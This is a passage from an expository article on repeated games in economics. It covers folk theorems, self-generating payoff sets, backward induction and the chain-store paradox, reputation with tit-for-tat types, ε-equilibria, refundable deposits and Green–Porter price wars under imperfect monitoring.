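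Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that a weaker condition than full dimensionality is enough. No two players may have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are the other's after a change of origin and scale. Only deviations by a single player matter for Nash equilibrium, so each player only needs a path that is worse for them than the paths that follow the other players' deviations. For example, if three players always share a total of 6, their payoffs lie in a plane, so full dimensionality fails. To support a payoff of 2 each, the players can still follow player 1's punishment with (1.8, 2.1, 2.1), player 2's with (2.1, 1.8, 2.1) and player 3's with (2.1, 2.1, 1.8). Each player then gets 2.1 after punishing another player and 1.8 after being punished, so they prefer to punish.

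Abreu and colleagues also show how to make punishers willing to randomize when a punishment requires it, by making later play depend on the action a punisher takes. If one action gives the punisher 1 more in the current round, the other must lead to a future reward worth exactly 1 more in discounted terms.

Their condition is close to necessary. If no two players can be driven to their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time, the folk theorem fails whenever two players have equivalent payoffs. For games that violate the condition, Quan Wen replaced the minmax payoff with an effective minmax payoff, which accounts for deviations by any player whose payoffs are equivalent to the punished player's. In the three-player matching game it is 1/4, the bound found above, and patient players can sustain any feasible payoff above it.

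### An equilibrium that pays half as much as one-shot play

The folk theorems also cover payoffs that nobody would want. Ray's *Repeated Games* works through a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only one-shot equilibrium is (A, A), which gives each player 4 and is the best outcome for both. The minmax payoff is 1, because a player whose opponent chooses C can get 1 by choosing A or B.

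Suppose the players choose (B, B) in every round, for 2 each. If anyone deviates, they choose (C, C) for two rounds and then return to (B, B), and any deviation from the punishment restarts it. There are three cases to check:

- On the path, a player who switches to A gets 3, then 0 twice, then 2 forever. Staying is optimal if $2 \ge 3(1-\delta) + 2\delta^3$, which holds for δ ≥ (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.37.
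- In the first punishment round, complying gives an average of 2δ². Switching to A or B gives 1 now and then the same punishment again. Complying is optimal if 2δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ √2/2 ≈ 0.71.
- In the second punishment round, complying gives 2δ, while a deviation gives the same payoffs as in the first. The incentive to comply is therefore stronger.

The strategies are subgame perfect for δ ≥ √2/2. Both players would get twice as much from (A, A) as from (B, B), and (A, A) is an equilibrium even of a single round. But a player who chooses A alone gets 3 instead of 4, and the other player responds with C. Reverting to the one-shot equilibrium would reward the deviator, so the players need a punishment worse than (B, B).

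The players could also begin with the punishment, which gives an even lower average payoff of 2δ². At δ = √2/2, this equals the minmax payoff of 1. Between that value and about δ = 0.79, two rounds of (C, C) leave the average above 1, but three rounds push it below 1, which the players would not accept. A public lottery over whether to play the third round can bring the average to exactly 1. At δ = 3/4, for example, two rounds give an average of 1.125, and adding a third with probability 4/9 lowers it to 1.

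### Payoffs at a fixed discount factor

The folk theorems apply when δ is close enough to 1, but we often want to know which payoffs players can sustain at a given δ. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed a method for finding the whole set of equilibrium payoffs instead of testing strategies one by one. They designed it for players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions, but it is simpler when players see the actions themselves.

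The idea is to treat continuation payoffs as promises. Let $W$ be a set of payoff combinations that the players might promise each other from the next round on. $W$ generates the payoffs $v$ if there are actions $a$ and a promise $w$ in $W$ such that, for every player $i$,

$$v_i = (1-\delta)\,g_i(a) + \delta w_i \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,d_i(a) + \delta \min_{w' \in W} w'_i.$$

As before, $d_i(a)$ is the most that player $i$ can get in this round by deviating. The inequality ensures that no player gains by deviating if their worst payoff in $W$ follows. Let $B(W)$ be the set of all payoffs that $W$ generates. $W$ is self-generating if $B(W)$ contains every payoff in $W$.

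Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 3/4 and let $W$ contain only (2, 2) and (1, 1). A cooperating player could gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so the continuation payoff promised to that player must exceed the lowest one in $W$, which is 1, by at least (1 − δ)/δ = 1/3. The promised payoff must therefore be at least 4/3. A defecting player needs no reward. Applying $B$ once gives the following payoffs.

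| Actions now | Promise of (1, 1) | Promise of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (D, D) | (1, 1) | (1.75, 1.75) |
| (C, D) | Player 1 would deviate | (1.5, 2.25) |
| (D, C) | Player 2 would deviate | (2.25, 1.5) |
| (C, C) | Both would deviate | (2, 2) |

The results include both (1, 1) and (2, 2), so $W$ is self-generating. The other three pairs are new. Applying $B$ again to all five produces more, such as (1.125, 2.4375), which comes from playing (C, D) with promised continuation payoffs of (1.5, 2.25).

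Every payoff in a self-generating set is the payoff of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the proof shows how to build the strategies. Each promise comes with actions for the current round and a new promise for every possible result. For (1.125, 2.4375), the instructions are:

| Current promise | Actions | Next promise | Next promise if one player alone deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.125, 2.4375) | (C, D) | (1.5, 2.25) | (1, 1) |
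| (1.5, 2.25) | (C, D) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (C, C) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (D, D) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

These four rows determine an action after every history. Before round one, the promise is (1.125, 2.4375), so player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. If they do, the promise becomes (1.5, 2.25) and they choose the same actions again. If round one instead ends in (D, D), player 1 alone has deviated, and both defect from then on. If it ends in (D, C), both have deviated, and they continue as if neither had. Without deviations, player 1 gets 0, 0, 2, 2, … and player 2 gets 3, 3, 2, 2, …, with discounted averages of 1.125 and 2.4375.

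By the one-shot deviation principle, checking the inequality for each promise is enough, provided that the players eventually receive what they were promised. They do, because a promise could be put off forever only if it grew by a factor of 1/δ in every round. Every promise in $W$ is feasible, and feasible payoffs are bounded, so this can't happen.

The set $V$ of all subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is self-generating, since any equilibrium consists of actions now and another equilibrium afterwards. It is the largest set $W$ for which $B(W) = W$, but it need not be the only one. The set containing only (1, 1) also generates exactly itself, because if future payoffs don't depend on what the players do now, they can only play a one-shot equilibrium now.

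To compute $V$, one can start with all feasible payoffs and apply $B$ repeatedly, which removes payoffs that cannot be sustained by any promised future payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 3/4, the lowest payoff in the set starts at 0, then rises to 0.25 and 0.4375. After $n$ steps it is $1 - 0.75^n$, which approaches the minmax payoff of 1.

With a public lottery, the set of equilibrium payoffs is the whole region allowed by the minmax bound. For example, player 1 can cooperate while player 2 defects. After each such round, a lottery has them repeat it with probability 2/3 or cooperate forever with probability 1/3. If either player deviates alone, both defect forever. Player 1 averages 1 and player 2 averages 2.5, the most player 2 can get in any equilibrium. A similar construction works for every δ ≥ 1/2. Below 1/2, (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff, so the set jumps from a single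 point to the whole region at δ = 1/2.

Other games have more complicated sets of equilibrium payoffs. The example in Abreu and Sannikov's *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (2014) is a market with two firms, three output levels each, and a one-shot equilibrium that pays (10, 4). Low output by both pays (16, 9), but firm 2 could get 13 by deviating. At δ = 0.3, the firms cannot keep output low in every round, because deviating would give firm 2 at least 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, more than the 9 it gets from low output. They can keep it low for one round if firm 2 expects at least 9.33 from the next round on, which they provide by sometimes choosing outputs that favour firm 2. At δ = 0.4, they can keep output low forever, and the lowest equilibrium payoffs are about 0.43 for firm 1 and 0 for firm 2. Abreu and Sannikov also prove that the set of equilibrium payoffs in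 a two-player game with a public lottery has at most three corners for each pair of actions. The limit in this game is therefore 27, but at δ = 0.4 the set has only six.

Pearce and colleagues prove that the set of equilibrium payoffs grows with δ, under conditions that include a public lottery when players observe every action. The result depends on the same players staying in the game. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) studies games in which players leave after a while and successors replace them. In these games, more patient players are easier to discipline, but patience can also shrink the range of payoffs feasible over a lifetime, so the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink as δ rises.

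### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing

Repetition makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 3/4, but permanent defection is still an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.5. The folk theorems don't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

Ali disagrees with economists who avoid repeated games because such games have many equilibria. If people interact repeatedly, he thinks a model that gives a unique prediction by leaving out the repetition deserves little trust. He would rather keep the repetition and add a principle for choosing among the equilibria, such as efficiency, simplicity or resistance to renegotiation.

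Another approach is to model how players arrive at an equilibrium, as *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) does. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and chooses a nearly optimal reply. From time to time, players test their beliefs against what they have observed and replace those that fail. They sometimes also replace a belief that passes, but less often when their own payoff is higher. The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current pattern of play. As replacements of passing beliefs become rare, play is almost always near equilibria that make the lowest payoff as high as possible.

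Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose quantities. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe the market accurately enough, then with suitable learning settings every firm earns more than in the one-shot equilibrium. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit. But the result depends on the learning rule as well as the game. If one firm experiments more readily than another at the same profit, the learning process tends to lead to equilibria in which that firm earns more.

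## Games with a known last round

In an infinitely repeated game, players can always punish a deviation in a later round. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish what happens in it. The one-shot equilibrium then determines play in every round of some games, but only near the end of others.

### Backward induction

Take a stage game in which player $i$ gets the same payoff $e_i$ in every one-shot equilibrium, whether there is one such equilibrium or many. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium of $T$ rounds, we can work out play from the end:

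1. In round $T$ only that round's payoffs matter. After every history the players therefore play a one-shot equilibrium, and player $i$ gets $e_i$.
2. In round $T-1$, player $i$ will get $e_i$ next whatever anyone does now. The augmented stage game is the stage game with the same number added to all of player $i$'s payoffs, which changes no best reply. The players therefore play a one-shot equilibrium again.
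3. In round $T-2$, player $i$ expects $2e_i$ from the last two rounds whatever happens now. The same step applies here and in every earlier round.

Discounting changes the constants in the backward induction argument but not its conclusion, and the argument holds for any finite number of rounds. Two players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a million times average 1 each, although they could average 2 if there were no last round and the discount factor δ were at least 1/2. Ray's *Repeated Games* points out that the argument works for any stage game with a unique equilibrium, including competition between firms that choose quantities.

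In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players defect in every round on the path of any Nash equilibrium, as in the two-round case. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, this is also true of correlated equilibria, in which players can base their actions on signals from a common source.

### The chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) applies backward induction to a game and reaches a result Selten found hard to accept. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn one potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor enters, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. Suppose the payoffs in each town are as follows:

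| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. Fighting in town 19 can't change what happens in town 20, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the store gets a total payoff of 40.

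Under backward induction, the eleventh competitor would enter and expect to share the market even if the store had fought the first ten entrants. Yet fighting looks much more sensible for the store than sharing the market. A fight costs it 2, and keeping out one later competitor gains it 3. If the store fought in the first town and the other 19 competitors stayed away, it would get 95. Trockel (1986) writes that the formal analysis does not confirm the deterrence that Selten found plausible.

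Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on subgame perfection. Rasmussen notes that "always fight, never enter" is a Nash equilibrium of the 20-town game. No competitor enters, so the store never fights and gets 100. Even with a single town, staying out is a best reply to a store that would fight. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the store would not want to fight once a competitor had entered.

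Selten accepts the logic of backward induction but expects well-informed players not to follow it. He thinks "secondary utilities", satisfactions that arise during play and are missing from the payoff table, could explain this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He finds this less satisfactory for the chain-store game, where the motive for fighting is the profit in later towns, which the payoffs already include. He proposes instead that people make decisions on three levels: routine, imagination and reasoning. Someone who understands the induction at the level of reasoning may still act on a decision reached at another level.

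### Cooperation before the last round

The backward induction argument fails if the last round has equilibria with different payoffs, as in the earlier two-round examples. Ray's notes give a stage game with two pure one-shot equilibria, (D, D) and (E, E).

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **E** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Although E pays more than C whatever the other player does, the players can plan two rounds that open with (C, C), followed by (D, D) if both complied and (E, E) otherwise. Complying gives 5 + 4δ. The best deviation is to E, which gives 6 + δ. The plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when

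$$5 + 4\delta \ge 6 + \delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With more rounds, the players can play (C, C) in all but the last. Cooperating in the second-to-last round again requires δ ≥ 1/3, and this is enough for the earlier rounds too, because a player who deviates earlier loses more. Over ten rounds without discounting, each player gets 9 × 5 + 4 = 49, compared with 40 from playing (D, D) throughout.

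If the gain from deviating were larger, the players could add closing rounds. A deviator would lose 3 in each one, so two would deter a player who could gain 5.

### Folk theorems for finite games

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves a folk theorem for games with a known last round. If the game is long enough, the average payoffs of subgame-perfect equilibria can come as close as we like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. This holds under weak conditions, mainly that every player has at least two different one-shot equilibrium payoffs.

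The game ends with a closing phase of $S$ rounds, which deters late deviations. If nobody has deviated, the players cycle through one-shot equilibria that include each player's favourite. If one player deviated shortly before this phase, they all repeat that player's worst one-shot equilibrium instead. Earlier deviations leave enough time for the punishments used in infinitely repeated games. $S$ does not depend on the game's length $T$, so the closing phase has little effect on the average payoff when $T$ is large.

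Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that not every player needs two one-shot equilibrium payoffs. In his example with three players, players 1 and 2 get 2 in every one-shot equilibrium, while player 3 gets anything from 2 to 3. The threats build on each other:

- Player 3 always prefers action L to action R in a single round. But a long enough ending that pays either 3 or 2 per round can make player 3 willing to play R for a while.
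- While player 3 plays R whatever the others do, players 1 and 2 face a different game, in which player 2's only equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2. The players can now threaten player 2 with a stretch of such rounds.
- With that threat, they can induce player 2 to play an action that holds player 1 to 0 while player 3 plays R. Player 1 normally gets 2, so they can now threaten player 1 as well.

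Without discounting, player 3 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff in a game of any length, player 2 only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19 rounds.

Smith says that a game like this one has recursively distinct Nash payoffs. If the chain of threats reaches every player, and no two players have equivalent payoffs, the folk theorem holds. If some players remain out of reach however the chain is built, each of them gets their one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for any number of rounds and any δ. So the range of a player's equilibrium payoffs cannot grow with $T$ but stop short of what the folk theorem allows.

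Smith's further claim that the same condition is necessary for Nash equilibrium can't be right in general. In Modica's Prisoner's Dilemma with a third, mutually harmful action, the one-shot equilibrium is unique, but the two-round game has a Nash equilibrium in which players cooperate in the first round.

A game without a last round does not always allow cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets $x$ and the other gets −3. The game has no last round, but the discount factor falls over time towards 1/2. With a constant discount factor, grim trigger needs δ ≥ 1/2 if $x$ = 4 and δ ≥ 3/5 if $x$ = 5. If $x$ = 4, the falling discount factor is always high enough, and sufficiently patient players can support every payoff the folk theorem allows.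 If $x$ = 5, it eventually becomes too low for anything but defection, and backward induction from that point rules out cooperation in every earlier round, however patient the players are at the start.

### When any departure is possible

Folk theorems show that repeated games can support a whole range of equilibrium payoffs. Yang and Rinard study a more basic question, whether there is some finite number of rounds for which the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium where players depart from one-shot equilibrium play after at least one history. They answer it completely for two-player games.

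Suppose first that the players use only pure strategies. Let $V_i$ be the set of payoffs that player $i$ gets in the pure one-shot equilibria, and $|V_i|$ the number of different payoffs in it. A departure is possible for some number of rounds exactly when one of these conditions holds:

1. $|V_1| > 1$, $|V_2| > 1$, and some pair of actions $(\hat a_1, \hat a_2)$ is not a one-shot equilibrium.
2. $|V_1| > 1$, $|V_2| = 1$, and there is a pair $(\hat a_1, \hat a_2)$ in which player 2 plays a best reply and player 1 does not:

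$$g_2(\hat a_1, \hat a_2) = \max_{a_2} g_2(\hat a_1, a_2), \qquad g_1(\hat a_1, \hat a_2) < \max_{a_1} g_1(a_1, \hat a_2).$$

3. The same as condition 2 with the players exchanged.

The players can threaten someone whose payoff varies between one-shot equilibria, but someone whose payoff is the same in all of them has to play a best reply in every round. In the game where the column player always gets 1, condition 2 holds, so the row player can choose an action in the first round that is not a best reply. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets none of the conditions.

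**Why the conditions are sufficient.** Let $b_i$ and $w_i$ be player $i$'s best and worst one-shot equilibrium payoffs, and let $x_i$ be the most that player $i$ could gain in one round by deviating from $(\hat a_1, \hat a_2)$. Under condition 1, the players open with this pair. They then spend $2k$ rounds alternating between player 1's best one-shot equilibrium and player 2's best. If player 1 alone deviated in round one, they replace player 1's best equilibrium with player 1's worst, and they do the same for player 2. Everything after round one is a one-shot equilibrium, so only round one needs checking. Player $i$ gains at most $x_i$ there and loses $k(b_i - w_i)$ later, so no one deviates if

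$$k \ge \max\left(\frac{x_1}{b_1 - w_1}, \frac{x_2}{b_2 - w_2}\right).$$

Under condition 2, player 2 is already playing a best reply and will get the same payoff later whatever happens. The players only have to deter player 1, which takes $k \ge x_1/(b_1 - w_1)$ closing rounds.

**Why one of them is necessary.** Suppose all three conditions fail.

- If there is no pure one-shot equilibrium, there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies at all, because the last round would have to be one.
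- If neither player's payoff varies, backward induction applies.
- If both payoffs vary, condition 1 can fail only because every pair of actions is a one-shot equilibrium, so the players have nothing to depart to.
- If only player 1's payoff varies, play in the last round is a one-shot equilibrium. Suppose that this is also true of the last $k$ rounds. Player 2 gets the same total from them whatever happens now, and so plays a best reply in the round before. Since condition 2 fails, player 1 is also playing a best reply in any such pair of actions. That round is therefore a one-shot equilibrium too, and the argument continues back to round one. The case where only player 2's payoff varies is the same.

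The theorem has the same form when players may randomize, with lotteries over actions in place of actions. Any departure that was possible without lotteries remains possible with them, and lotteries sometimes make new departures possible. In the pure one-shot equilibria of the following game from Yang and Rinard, player 1 gets either 3 or 2 and player 2 always gets 2.

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
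| $a_1$ | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| $b_1$ | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| $c_1$ | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whenever player 2 plays a best reply to a pure action of player 1, that action is also a best reply to player 2's, so pure strategies cannot produce a departure from one-shot equilibrium. Now let player 1 choose $a_1$ with probability 1/4 and $c_1$ with probability 3/4 in the first of two rounds. Player 2's best reply is $b_2$, against which $a_1$ gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and the other actions give 2. If the players then play $(a_1, a_2)$ in round two after $a_1$, and $(b_1, b_2)$ otherwise, player 1 gets a total of 4 from every first-round action and is willing to randomize.

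A departure from one-shot equilibrium actions may be possible only in a very long game. If player 1's payoff is changed from 1 to −98 in the two cells where both players get 1, no departure is possible in fewer than 50 rounds, though 102 rounds are enough. Checking two rounds, then three, and so on therefore cannot settle the question for an arbitrary stage game, because the search might never end. Yang and Rinard give an algorithm that settles it from the stage game alone.

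Both players can gain from playing actions that are not a one-shot equilibrium. In the example where each player can get $3T - 2$ over $T$ rounds instead of $2T$, one such pair of actions gives each player 3 per round. The players choose it for the first $T - 2$ rounds, then play the one-shot equilibrium that gives each of them 2 per round for the last two. After any deviation, they switch to a one-shot equilibrium that gives each of them 1 per round for the rest of the game. A player who deviates in round $T - 2$ therefore loses 2 over the last two rounds, which is enough to deter the deviation.

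The possibility of departing from one-shot equilibrium in a repeated game neither implies a folk theorem nor follows from one. Suppose each of two players chooses whether the other gets 0 or 1, with no effect on their own payoff. Every pair of actions is then a one-shot equilibrium, so no departure is possible, but a single round already supports every payoff a folk theorem would allow. Yang and Rinard also discuss a three-player game in which players can depart from one-shot equilibrium but the folk theorem fails. Players 2 and 3 always get the same payoff as each other, and each averages at least 1/2 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, although their minmax payoffs are 0.

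For games with more than two players, Yang and Rinard give one condition that is sufficient and a different one that is necessary. They leave open whether a single condition can be both, and whether any algorithm can decide the question.

### Doubt about the opponent

When the one-shot equilibrium is unique, something else in the game has to change for cooperation to return. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) change what one player knows. Player 2 believes that with a small probability $p$, player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise player 1 is free to choose and has the usual payoffs. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, which requires every choice to be optimal given beliefs that the players update from what they have seen.

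We set the payoff from mutual defection to 0, so in each round mutual cooperation gives each player 1, defecting against a cooperator gives 2, and cooperating against a defector gives −1. Suppose $n$ rounds are left.

1. If player 1 ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not, both players know that player 1 is free to choose. Backward induction applies, and both get 0 from then on.
2. If player 2 defected in the last round, a free player 1 defects now. Cooperating would give player 1 away and also cost 1 in this round.
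3. Player 2 can cooperate until player 1 first defects, and defect from then on. If player 2 cooperated in the last round, this is worth at least $pn - 1$, because the partnership lasts all $n$ rounds with probability at least $p$ and otherwise costs player 2 at most 1. If player 2 defected in the last round, repairing the relationship costs another round, which leaves at least $p(n-1) - 2$.
4. A free player 1 can imitate tit-for-tat. The two players' totals then differ by at most 3, so player 1 can expect at least $p(n-1) - 5$.
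5. Suppose player 2 has just cooperated. If player 1 defects, player 1 gets at most 2 now and 0 afterwards. If player 1 cooperates, the worst case is −1 now and $p(n-2) - 5$ afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better when

$$p(n-2) - 6 > 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \frac{8}{p} + 2.$$

If $p$ is 1/10, a free player 1 imitates tit-for-tat exactly until at most 82 rounds remain, so player 2 learns nothing and $p$ stays at 1/10. Until then, player 2 is in effect playing against tit-for-tat and loses more than it gains by defecting. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds with a defection has a limit that depends on $p$ but not on the length of the game. With these payoffs and $p$ = 1/10, the limit is 266. In any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both players, they cooperate until at most 83 rounds remain.

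These limits are far from tight. If player 2 were certain that player 1 was playing tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last 11 rounds, but player 2 would defect only in the last round.

Player 1 imitates tit-for-tat even if player 2 knows that player 1 is free to choose, as long as player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 hopes to deceive player 2, and player 2 pretends to be deceived because that gives player 2 a higher payoff. The same applies if player 1 knows that player 2 knows, but player 2 isn't sure of this, and so on.

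The kind of doubt matters, however. Unusual payoffs within single rounds would not lead a player to choose tit-for-tat. If the only doubt is whether one player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, both players still defect in every round. If each player has this doubt about the other, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without such cooperation.

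Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with a suitable kind of doubt about the players' types, a finitely repeated game can support any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. They thought one might then judge an equilibrium by how strange a type of player it requires. Benoît and Krishna show that this doesn't work, because a single type can support all of these payoffs. This player is indifferent between all outcomes and therefore willing to carry out any punishment. The others only need to suspect that such players might appear towards the end of the game, so Benoît and Krishna think "senility" is a better description than irrationality.

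Players may also be unsure how long the game will last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. Rasmussen points out that a random ending is not enough if everyone knows a date by which the game must be over, because backward induction can start from that date.

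### Accepting slightly less than the best

Roy Radner left the game unchanged and weakened the definition of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by more than ε by changing strategy. When two players use grim trigger in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated $T$ times without discounting, each player's best deviation is to defect only in the last round. This raises their total payoff by 1 and their average by $1/T$. If ε = 0.1, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium when $T \geq 10$.

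One objection is that a small average gain can add up to a large total. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, a player might give up a total of 100. Benoît and Krishna therefore also consider a limit on the total gain, following work by Chou and Geanakoplos. Grim trigger meets this limit for any $T$ if players are willing to give up a total of 1. But they would give up all of it in the last round, by accepting 2 when they could get 3, so the sacrifice is no longer small compared with the remaining payoff.

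In games where players choose from a continuous range, such as quantities of output, the total gain that players must be willing to give up can be as small as we like. For example, when two firms have no costs and face a price of 2 minus their total output, each produces 2/3 in the one-shot equilibrium and earns about 0.444. If both produce slightly less, each firm's profit rises by much more than it could gain by deviating. They can do this in the last round if each is willing to give up a gain of 0.0006.

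| Round | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm | Gain from deviating | Loss in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.65 | 0.455 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Second to last | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.0100 | 0.0106 |
| Third to last | 0.53 | 0.498 | 0.0420 | 0.0461 |
| All earlier rounds | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0625 | at least 0.0999 |

After a deviation, both firms play the one-shot equilibrium in every remaining round. Each row depends on the profits in the rows above it. In the fourth-to-last round and all earlier rounds, the firms can share the full monopoly profit. They depart from exact optimization only in the last round.

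### Refundable deposits

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact optimization and full information but adds moves to the game. In each round, after seeing what everyone did, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns the deposits after the last round, except to the first player who deviated. After any deviation, the players switch to the one-shot equilibrium that is worst for the deviator and stop paying deposits. The last round is no longer a one-shot game, because a player who deviates in it loses their accumulated deposits.

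In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting in the last round, so each player must have at least 1 at stake by then. Suppose there are three rounds, δ = 0.9, and each player pays a deposit of 0.2 after round one and another of 0.8 after round two. The table gives each player's discounted payoff from the current round on, leaving out deposits already paid.

| Round | Cooperate and pay the deposit | Defect and pay nothing more |
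|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.31 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the deposits, no player gains by defecting, so cooperation in all three rounds is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The deposits cost each player 0.11 because the money is returned later than it was paid. Without them, cooperating would give 5.42. Defecting in all three rounds would give 2.71.

The deposits in this example are large compared with a round's payoff, but in longer games they can be very small. A deposit of $d$ in every round has a total discounted cost of at most $d/(1-\delta)$, however long the game lasts, while the amount at stake, $Td$, grows without limit as the game gets longer. Salizzoni and colleagues use this to prove that if Nash reversion sustains a sequence of actions in the infinitely repeated game with some margin, then with deposits that sequence is an equilibrium path of any long enough finite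 game. For patient players, this covers any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their worst one-shot equilibrium payoff.

The proof uses equal deposits, which can require a very long game. Cheaper schemes collect most of the money late and need only two or three rounds for most of the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Salizzoni and colleagues take from earlier experiments and theory. Even with deposits, players must be patient enough that δ is above 1/2 to cooperate in every round with the payoffs used here, since otherwise mutual cooperation would fail even without a last round.

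The players make no commitments, but the intermediary must observe everyone's actions and keep to a refund rule fixed before the game begins. It never needs money of its own, because it returns to each player at most what that player paid in.

The players can also use deposits to support a milder punishment than a return to the one-shot equilibrium. Salizzoni and colleagues consider a public goods game in which nobody contributes in the one-shot equilibrium. After a deviation, some members of the group can instead keep contributing, because their deposits give them a reason to. The deviator benefits from these contributions, so everyone must have more at stake from the start.

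## When players cannot see everything

The threats in earlier sections rely on everyone seeing every action. Players often see less. A firm, for example, may know its own output and the market price but not what its rivals produce. A strategy can depend only on what its player has observed, so a player must choose the same action, or the same lottery over actions, after any two histories that look alike to that player. Players who repeat a one-shot equilibrium after every history are unaffected, because they don't need to observe anything. Strategies that respond to the past are harder to sustain, and how much harder depends on what the players cannot see.

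### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Everyone sees the market price, which depends on total output and on a random demand shock that nobody observes. A low price can therefore mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price and a number $T$, and play as follows:

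1. In a normal round, each firm produces an agreed output, lower than in the one-shot equilibrium.
2. If the price stays at or above the trigger, the next round is also normal.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, all firms produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs for $T-1$ rounds, whatever the price does in the meantime.
4. They then return to normal rounds.

Let $v_i$ be firm $i$'s expected profit in a normal round, $e_i$ its expected profit in the one-shot equilibrium, and $F$ the probability that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies. The firm's average payoff from the start of a normal round is

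$$V_i = e_i + \frac{(1-\delta)(v_i - e_i)}{1-\delta + F(\delta - \delta^T)}.$$

A firm that overproduces earns more in the current round but raises the probability of a price war. In equilibrium, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the players see only a public signal, good or bad, instead of each other's actions. The payoffs in the table are now averages, and what a player gets in a single round depends only on their own action and the signal. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. After a bad signal both defect for $k$ rounds, then cooperate again. With $S = \delta + \delta^2 + \cdots + \delta^k$, each player averages

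$$1 + \frac{1}{1 + 0.1\,S}.$$

Defecting gains a player 1 now and raises the probability of a war by 0.4. A war lowers a player's payoff by $S/(1+0.1S)$, where $S$ is the discounted number of war rounds, so cooperation is optimal when $0.4\,S \ge 1 + 0.1\,S$, or $S \ge 10/3$. At δ = 0.9, wars must last at least five rounds to meet this condition. With five-round wars, each player averages 1.73 per round. Ten-round wars would lower the average to 1.63, and permanent defection after the first bad signal would lower it to 1.53.

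Both players cooperate in every normal round of this equilibrium. A bad signal still comes after ten normal rounds on average, so the players spend about a third of all rounds in wars that neither caused by cheating. Each can work out that the other had no reason to defect and that a bad signal can only be bad luck.

Green and Porter give two reasons why firms take part in a price war anyway. Once the war has begun, no firm gains by refusing to join, just as with Nash reversion. And if firms overlooked low prices, overproducing would go unpunished, so they would not restrict output. The renegotiation objection applies here too, since all the firms would gain by cancelling the war together.

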